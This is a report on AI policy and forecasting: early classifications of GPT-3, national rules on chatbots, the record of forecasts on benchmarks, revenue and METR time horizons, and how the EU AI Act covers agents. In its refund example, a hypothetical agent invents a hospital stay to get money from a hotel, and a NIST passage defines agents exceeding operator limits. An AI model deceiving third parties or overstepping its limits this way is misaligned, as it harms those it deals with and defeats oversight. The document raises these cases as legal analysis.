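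The experts recognised that GPT-3 was difficult to classify. They called it a "general purpose AI system" that could in theory serve any part of the economy, and wrote that a creative-writing app built on it should be treated differently from one that gives medical advice. They then classified only the creative-writing app. Its users were amateurs who could opt out, its deployment was narrow, and no essential service depended on it. It had low autonomy because a person had to decide what to do with the text. The experts saw possible effects on elections, freedom of thought, education and work, but answered "TBD" when asked whether it could displace workers and whether anyone had a way to evaluate its output.

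Those are fair answers for creative writing. For medical advice, the experts would have had to add effects on health, and they might have thought differently about how much a frightened user really decides. The form can describe either app, but a public chatbot serves as both at once, and as thousands of others. A slide at the launch event included the warning that for GPT-3 "nearly all responses depend on the specific application context!"

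Some of the technical answers were wrong. The OECD experts wrote that GPT-3 could take in 2,048 characters, about a page, but the limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. They also classed it as a model that evolves while in use, although using GPT-3 did not change its parameters. Neither error affected the result much, but both suggest that even a group of more than 60 experts had limited experience with the model.

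The OECD already had evidence that the method worked less well for general systems. When it tested a draft in mid-2021, it received more than 850 survey responses, 151 of them complete. Respondents agreed more about how to classify specific applications, such as credit scoring, than general ones, such as a voice assistant. Nine months before ChatGPT was released, the OECD concluded that its framework was "best suited to specific applications".

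The Future of Life Institute took part in the same test and tried to make the form fail. Its *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* described using GPT-3 to write personalised Facebook posts that would persuade supporters of one party not to vote. The institute reported that a dangerous system could easily be rated low-risk, and that a provider could "game the form without explicitly lying". It attributed this partly to the framework being designed for narrow AI, and asked for questions about how general a system was, such as whether it could do many tasks. The institute had picked its examples to make this point. Still, the published form let experts list several tasks for GPT-3 but had no question about how general it was.

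### Britain's start-up with a language model

British ministers also considered general systems, though at first mostly distant ones. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) gave spam filters, navigation apps and payment checks as examples of everyday AI, but also promised to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence that did not share human aims. It listed language modelling among the past decade's advances, named deepfakes and targeted misinformation as present dangers, and expected AI to become "more general" and spread to more fields. It promised better monitoring of AI progress but no new rules. Since 2018 the government had left AI to each sector's existing regulators, and the strategy only asked whether that should continue.

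Ten months later, the UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) came closer to anticipating ChatGPT than any other Western government document of the time. Officials asked how to protect people's rights from "large language models trained on content harvested from the web". Their first example of a technology that needed attention, listed before the self-driving car, was a language model that produces text or pictures from a short prompt. They listed leaks of personal information, harmful language and bias as its risks, but not false statements.

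The officials also described an imaginary start-up that had built a customer-service product on a large language model. It hoped to move into legal advice, financial advice and "potentially even medical advice", but was holding back because it did not know which rules would apply. They proposed that the relevant regulators issue guidance, jointly if necessary.

This example describes well what people soon wanted from chatbots, but its imaginary company enters one regulated field at a time and can look up the rules before each move. ChatGPT began answering legal, financial and medical questions all on the same day. The example also leaves out the laboratory that supplied the company's language model. The government wanted to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and saw no need for legislation at that stage. Its argument against a fixed central list of risks, that such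 a list could quickly go out of date, has held up. EU governments were by then trying to repair the gaps in theirs.

In December 2022 the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the British government, wrote a draft memo on language models, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*. The council warned that the models could state falsehoods, that people might mistake them for human beings, and that hostile states were probably already using them for disinformation. It mentioned GPT-3 but not ChatGPT, which was then days or weeks old. Its main advice was that Britain was behind and should build its own model. It included talks on regulation in a list of further work.

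### Warnings about machine-written text, and China's rules

Several people had foreseen particular harms from generated text. In May 2021 Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021), at a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, concluded that GPT-3 could greatly reduce the work of writing disinformation and extend its reach. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that Ben Buchanan expected freely available versions of GPT-3 to appear and defeat OpenAI's attempt to control access. Researchers at Huawei had already trained a Chinese-language model of similar size. Because machine-written text is hard to detect, Buchanan recommended that social media companies target the fake accounts that spread it.

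The researchers also thought such systems "more adept as fabulists than as staid truth-tellers", which could have served as a warning about ChatGPT. But they were writing about deliberate deception, not about a student who believes a made-up reference because a chatbot supplied it.

China went further and made rules. On 25 November 2022 its internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration) and two ministries issued provisions on "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. They had published a first draft in January. Deepfakes were a major concern, but the provisions' list of techniques began with text and included question-and-answer dialogue. If a program wrote or conversed like a person and might mislead the public, its provider had to label the output clearly. Providers also had to verify users' identities, deal with illegal content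 and rumours, and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion.

These rules deserve credit for covering public chatbots before almost anyone had used a good one, but the regulators did not need to foresee that chatbots would become popular. The Chinese state already controlled what people published online, so a program that could publish endlessly was an obvious thing to regulate. The provisions also avoided the EU's difficulty with purpose, because they applied to anything that generated text, whatever the text was for.

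The table compares what each document would have meant for a company that offered a public chatbot.

| Document | AI its writers mainly had in mind | What the chatbot's maker would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Systems that recommend, predict or decide | Nothing binding; advice to manage risks and tell people it is AI |
| OMB guidance, 2020 | "Narrow" systems for specialised tasks | Nothing new, unless an agency decided to act |
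| US security commission, 2021 | Military, intelligence and economic uses | Nothing |
| UK government strategy, 2021 | Everyday tools, and distant general intelligence | Obey existing law |
| OECD framework, February 2022 | Specific applications | Nothing binding; a separate profile for each use |
| UK government paper, July 2022 | Many kinds, including language models | Obey existing law and consider guidance from several regulators |
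| OSTP Blueprint, October 2022 | Systems that make or aid decisions | Nothing binding; advice to test it and notify users |
| China's provisions, November 2022 | Programs that generate text, images or sound | Label output, verify users, deal with illegal content, register |

### What governments did in 2023

The research firm Cullen International observed that by June 2023 policymakers had moved from discussing AI in general to discussing generative AI, which produces text or images. Italy had been the first Western country to act. On 30 March, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT made false statements about people and that nothing kept young children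 from using it. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then reopened the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and an age check.

The authority relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which dates from 2016 and does not mention language models. It applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including OpenAI. Every other EU country had the same law and Britain had a near copy, yet none of their regulators blocked ChatGPT. The law made quick action possible, but the people in charge decided whether to take it.

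China published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no company could have guaranteed of a language model. After companies and academics objected, the final version, in force from 15 August, called for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempted systems not offered to the public, but kept the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values". Baidu, the search company, opened its chatbot to the general public at the end of August.

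The American government began with voluntary commitments on safety testing, which seven companies made at the White House in July. That month, news also came out that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI under ordinary consumer-protection law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, required companies to report safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. That was over 300 times what GPT-3 had needed, so the requirement was aimed at future models rather than the chatbot that had prompted the debate.

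Wang and colleagues criticize thresholds like this one. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to most harms, since a small model can produce misinformation and a very large one may be used only to model the climate. They would accept such a threshold for a severe and plausible danger that rules about uses cannot address, provided the threshold's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The order also gave federal agencies many tasks. One result was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set rules for the government's own use of AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a new AI order three days later. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) then replaced the 2024 memo.

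On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. Britain also set up an institute to test such models. It passed no law, but its thinking had changed since July 2022, when the government wanted to regulate only uses of AI. In February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* included a chapter on whether developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI systems" should have new responsibilities.

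### Which starting point adapted fastest

Counting from ChatGPT's launch gives a rough comparison.

| Starting point | Step | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules issued often (China) | Deep-synthesis provisions take effect | 41 |
| A broad law already in force (Italy) | Order against OpenAI | 120 |
| Narrow rules issued often (China) | Generative AI measures take effect | 258 |
| No AI statute (United States) | Executive order | 334 |
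| A broad law still under negotiation (EU) | Duties for general-purpose models take effect | 976 |
| No AI statute (Britain) | No new binding rule by February 2024 | – |

China was the fastest to issue rules on two occasions. Its regulators could act without waiting for a parliament, and each set of rules built on the one before. The register of algorithms, for example, came from rules on recommendation systems that had taken effect in March 2022. But companies had to keep up with new requirements every few months, and the first draft of the rules on generative AI included a requirement that was impossible to meet. The speed is also hard to separate from a political system in which nobody could hold the regulator accountable in an election. A democracy could also write short, specific rules, but probably not as quickly.

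Italy could act within four months because the data-protection law was already in force and applies to personal data whatever the technology. Breadth can let regulators act quickly once a law is in force, but it also made the AI Act slow to negotiate. An old law covers only its own subject, so the Italian authority could demand an age check and a privacy notice but had no power over the quality of ChatGPT's medical advice unless the advice involved personal data.

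Governments without a statute could adopt and drop policies easily. The American order came out almost two years before the EU's duties took effect, but it lasted less than fifteen months, and companies that had planned around it had to start again. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

Britain's delay is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and consequences in most cases, which is close to what British officials proposed in July 2022. A government that agrees with them loses little by waiting to legislate on models. But they also think the few companies that train the models should bear some responsibility, because those companies control what everyone else builds on. British regulators of medicine, finance and data could each claim authority over part of what ChatGPT did, but none was responsible for the whole model.

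## How forecasts have done since ChatGPT

Forecasters had as much reason as governments to change their methods after 2022. They had badly underestimated two of the best-known benchmark scores, and no tournament had included a question about how many people would use a chatbot. Enough of their later forecasts can now be checked to see whether they learned. At least one large group did well at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead.

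### Benchmark scores in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website and newsletter AI Digest asked people to predict how far AI would advance in 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
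| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Do simple jobs on a computer, such as copying slides | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Solve problems from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning programs (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the result, even though the score rose twentyfold. Hypermind's forecasters had faced a similar problem with MATH and were off by nearly 38 points. But the 2025 respondents who answered late had less of the rise left to predict, because OpenAI announced a model called o3 after the survey opened. The model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

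The forecasters' worst miss was on Cybench, where their median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they had left. Some forecasters had called the test hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others expected laboratories to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is higher than the test allows.

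It is less clear that anyone had learned from earlier mistakes. Half of these respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 had put it at 2047, so the AI Digest may have attracted people who already expected fast progress. But optimism alone doesn't explain the result, because respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as the rest. The five scores also tend to rise together, so they provide fewer than five independent tests.

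### The forecasts that were still too low

Other forecasters did much worse over nearly the same period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also organised the XPT. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best model scored about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but a model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

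In August 2025, a well-informed forecaster predicted a lower figure for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents had predicted, months earlier, for the end of 2025, so whatever the respondents had got right had not spread very far.

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, as in the XPT. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That assessment may be slightly too generous to them, because a panellist has to write down a percentage and a date, while a chief executive's prediction in an interview usually leaves the scorer some room for interpretation.

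Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about gains in percentage points. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and if it doubles again, it will reach 8%, not 6%.

Researchers seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054, even though AI had moved closer to solving such problems in the meantime. Todd's account of the later survey uses the example of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports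 that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases.

A median of 27 years does leave some chance of an early result. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of a solution within three years is:

1 − 2^(−3/27) = 7%

The researchers therefore did not call it impossible, and it would be forgivable to be surprised once by something given a 7% chance. But by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected AI to find it much harder to have new ideas than to find answers that somebody already knew, as in FrontierMath. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American security commission, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

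### Money, use and effects

The AI Digest's respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of this was the organisers' fault. They gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still more than $8 billion below the actual result.

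A year later the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the same kind of error. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd has since made a higher forecast than nearly everyone, with a median of $225 billion for the leading laboratories at the end of 2026, and thinks it may be too high.

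Revenue helps pay for chips, so a forecaster who expects half the actual revenue is likely to underestimate spending on training too, as XPT participants did. Forecasts of everyday use were also too low, though by less. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Forecasts of wider effects have a mixed record. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting without human control, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of weapon, and they were apparently right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave real help to someone with basic training, which they had also thought unlikely. Respondents overestimated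 public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

Forecasters have partly corrected one error of 2018 to 2022, since some of them can now predict benchmark results a year ahead. They still underestimate spending and use, though they now ask about such things. Epoch AI suspects that people do worse on real-world effects because they have so little good data to extrapolate from. This is probably true of danger ratings and public opinion, but it's a weak explanation for the revenue forecasts, since revenue was visibly growing quickly.

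### How long a task an agent can finish

Benchmarks become less useful as AI models approach the maximum score. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, after which forecasters could learn little from it about the next model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, uses a measure with no upper limit. It applies to autonomous agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by running programs, searching files and correcting their own mistakes.

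METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple version, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would take, and the agent may finish much sooner. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that it succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. Those two points make b about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly one chance in four of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

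When METR first published this measure in March 2025, the best horizon was about one hour and had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 would have given a time horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. METR had also noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months, which would have given between 16 and about 100 hours. The true figure was in that range, but to expect it, a forecaster had to trust data from just six models over six years of history. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once laboratories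 could no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly. The pace had not slowed by November 2026.

Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast training costs well and now works at METR, raised her forecast within two months. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

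The table shows her forecasts alongside some others. The AI 2027 figure is one reader's estimate from a graph. The eight-hour figure comes from a fast scenario that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought plausible, not from his central estimate.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast scenario | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| AI 2027 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | Models reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
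| Most of the institute's panel | 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Models reached it in April 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November, on new tasks |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | The same |

On these numbers, the forecast Cotra disowned looks better than its replacement. The comparison may be unfair to her, because the 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks. She had also warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure agents by the end of the year.

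The exact horizons are less reliable than the growth rate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the set it adopted in January 2026, and had estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

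Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth before 2025 may have been easier to achieve for this reason, but this can't explain the growth since, which began from an hour.

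Cotra doubts that the measure means much for very long tasks. An hour-long search for one fault in a program is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. She compares such a project to a school test of a hundred sums, which is a hundred half-minute tasks. If all long work could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do two weeks' work could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project use an understanding of the whole that nobody writes down.

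### Agents that fell short

Agents have also fallen short of some forecasts. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that month that the best score was 75%, and by the end of the year it had reached only 80.9%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much larger training runs might produce a sudden jump, but he found steady improvement, somewhat faster than in 2024.

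The gap between tests and real work is wider. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its target of an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later OpenAI published results for agents working without help. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but failed 75% of complex programming jobs for running finished models. The September announcement was about agents directed by a person, so these results don't contradict it. But a 46% success rate puts OpenAI's internal horizon at around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

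*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the gap look larger still by using an 80% success threshold. Naam estimated that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. This was 133 times what OpenAI had found in its own work, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. However, Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from other benchmark scores, and METR did not measure it. In October, Todd still thought that about six hours at 80% success by the end of the year was on track, and even that would be 30 times OpenAI's figure.

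One objection Naam discusses is that some tasks inside a company may be impossible. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks that staff give an agent, perhaps because the idea being tested doesn't work. The agent must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. METR's tasks seldom have this problem, since people have finished most of them. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI or Google, may be ahead of both.

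Agents are also weaker on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. METR staff scored new AI tests that models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at tasks of this kind.

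### What forecasters disagree about now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has changed its forecasts several times. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for its events, but their medians were later. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028 in April, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed.

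By August the group trusted time horizons somewhat less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up programmers and extrapolate that trend.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these estimates that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up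 that large by November.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Extending recent progress in a straight line puts the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, while extending what staff report about their own speed puts it in mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report in much the same way and thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration.

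The group's record is a good reason to consider its forecasts. By its own scoring, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. But the new dates agree with each other partly because most of them draw on evidence from one company, Anthropic, including some employees' estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. It is also awkward to forecast with a model that had just given what happened less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason for the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

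Some forecasters expect AI to take much longer to match people at everything. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it will take several decades. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure progress towards high-level machine intelligence, and that this is a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland. The low forecasts on FrontierMath are therefore only weak evidence against long timelines. The revenue figures are stronger evidence against them, because they suggest that AI is becoming useful faster than either camp predicted.

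Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with the AI Futures Project about what will set the pace at which AI changes society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think that people and organisations will set that pace. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs sooner but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. AI's small effects on employment and output so far fit this view. The revenue figures fit it less well, because organisations have evidently started paying for AI much faster than most forecasters expected.

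The AI Futures Project's strongest reply is that slow institutions matter less if AI first speeds up AI research, because a laboratory can hand its own experiments to agents without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Kapoor and colleagues answer that agents can't yet do that kind of research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and in their own trial, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the best agents wrote. A handful of rejected papers and a redacted report about one company are both weak evidence of what agents will do in a year. The AI Futures Project's main prediction can be checked at the end of 2027. Kapoor and colleagues have not set a date, but they plan to repeat their trial with each generation of models, and papers that reviewers accept would be evidence against their view.

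## How present rules handle autonomous agents

Companies already use agents for customer service, recruitment and other office work. Legislators wrote most of the rules that apply to these agents with chatbots or older software in mind. Today's legal definitions of AI are broad enough to cover agents, so legislators have not repeated the EU's omission of 2021. But a company's duties still depend largely on what its system is for, and an agent can cause harm in pursuing a harmless purpose.

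### Acting instead of answering

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a chatbot drafts an abusive letter to a hotel, nothing happens until someone sends it, whereas an agent can send the letter itself.

*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding, software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment system. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and the contents of the current web page, and the model produces an instruction, such as to click a button. The scaffolding carries out the instruction and gives the model the new page. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or something stops it.

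If each step of an agent's task has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99^100). The error may affect someone who never chose to deal with an agent, such as the owner of a website the agent visits.

### A refund under the EU AI Act

Suppose a travel company builds an agent on an AI lab's model and offers it to customers in the EU under its own name. A customer who missed her hotel stay asks the agent to get her money back. The hotel's online refund form requires a reason, and she hasn't given one that would qualify. The agent writes that she was in hospital and submits the form, and the hotel pays.

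The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act has no separate category for agents, but that its existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for general-purpose models apply to the laboratory that develops the model, and the rules for AI systems apply to whoever turns it into an agent.

| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties in late 2026 |
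|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of the model | Document the model and inform the travel company; if the model has systemic risk, also consider its use in agents |
| Travel company | Provider of the agent, and its deployer if it runs the agent itself | Tell customers that they are dealing with AI; avoid banned forms of manipulation |
| Customer | None, as a private person | None |
| Hotel | None | None |

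The law firm CMS points out that an agent's risk category still depends on its use. The travel company has few duties because refunds are not on the Act's high-risk list. If it used the same agent to choose between job applicants, the strict requirements would apply, though only from December 2027. Under the final Act, employers who use a public assistant to rank CVs will also count as providers of a high-risk system, which closes the gap in the 2021 draft.

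None of this helps the hotel. The agent's purpose, getting a customer her money back, never changed. The harm came from its method, which nobody at the travel company chose or knew about. The drafters could list dangerous uses in 2021, but no list could cover every harmful way of pursuing a permitted use. For high-risk systems, the Act leaves that problem to the provider's risk assessment. For an ordinary agent, only the laboratory may have to assess risks, and only those that could do serious harm across society. The ban on manipulation doesn't solve the problem either, because it covers deception likely to cause significant harm, and one hotel refund is unlikely to qualify.

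### What the Act leaves unclear

It can be hard to tell who the provider is, because many arrangements fall between buying an agent and building one. If the travel company had bought a finished agent and only typed in some instructions, it would be the deployer and the seller would be the provider. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the industry body AAIF, warns that a company can have duties of its own even if the underlying model complies with the law. In its example, which also involves an agent that issues refunds, the company may later have to show which model ran, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. The advice is sensible, but the Act's detailed rules on keeping logs apply only to high-risk systems.

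It is also unclear whether anyone must tell the hotel that it is dealing with a machine. Since August 2026, AI systems intended to interact directly with people have had to be identifiable to them as AI. The agent in the example filled in a form, which a clerk may have read the next morning or a program may have processed. Providers must also mark generated text in a way that computers can detect, but a one-line reason in a form leaves little room for a mark. The Commission mentions both duties in its answer on agents but does not discuss a case like this one.

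The authorities would probably never hear of the refund. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. Of a thousand false refund claims, each against a different hotel, possibly none would have to be reported.

The problem is harder when the hotel has an agent too. Suppose the travel company's agent cancels and rebooks a room whenever the price falls, and the hotel's agent cuts the price whenever someone cancels. Each action is reasonable alone, but together the agents could cancel and rebook the same room repeatedly. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges such risks. But the code gives no guidance on how to reduce them or whether the model's provider is responsible for them.

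Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, focuses on agents from different companies that deal with each other, since a single provider can at least control its own agents. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and connects them to outside systems. That would suit the travel company's agent, but no single company runs the software on both sides of the transaction.

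The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It is monitoring developments and has invited bids for technical work that includes testing the safety and security of agents.

### What governments have written about agents

Most official documents on agents are advice. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends that companies limit in advance what an agent can access and decide which steps need a person's approval. A travel company that followed it might require approval before its agent submits any form in a customer's name. Britain's data-protection regulator has said in a report that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. NIST, the American standards institute, has started work on standards for agents' security and identity. If agents had a standard way to identify themselves, a hotel's website could recognise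 one and reject its form.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The practices range from technical controls and monitoring to notifying the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that compromise the limits its operator set, even implicitly. Companies that only use agents "may" apply the practices too, so the travel company is at the edge of the intended audience.

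Two California laws affect agents, although neither is specifically about them. One prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The other requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
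|---|---|---|
| California's law on the autonomy defence | In effect from January 2026 | Binding |
| California's law on incident reports | In effect from January 2026 | Binding, but only for the gravest incidents |
| Singapore's framework | January 2026 | Voluntary |
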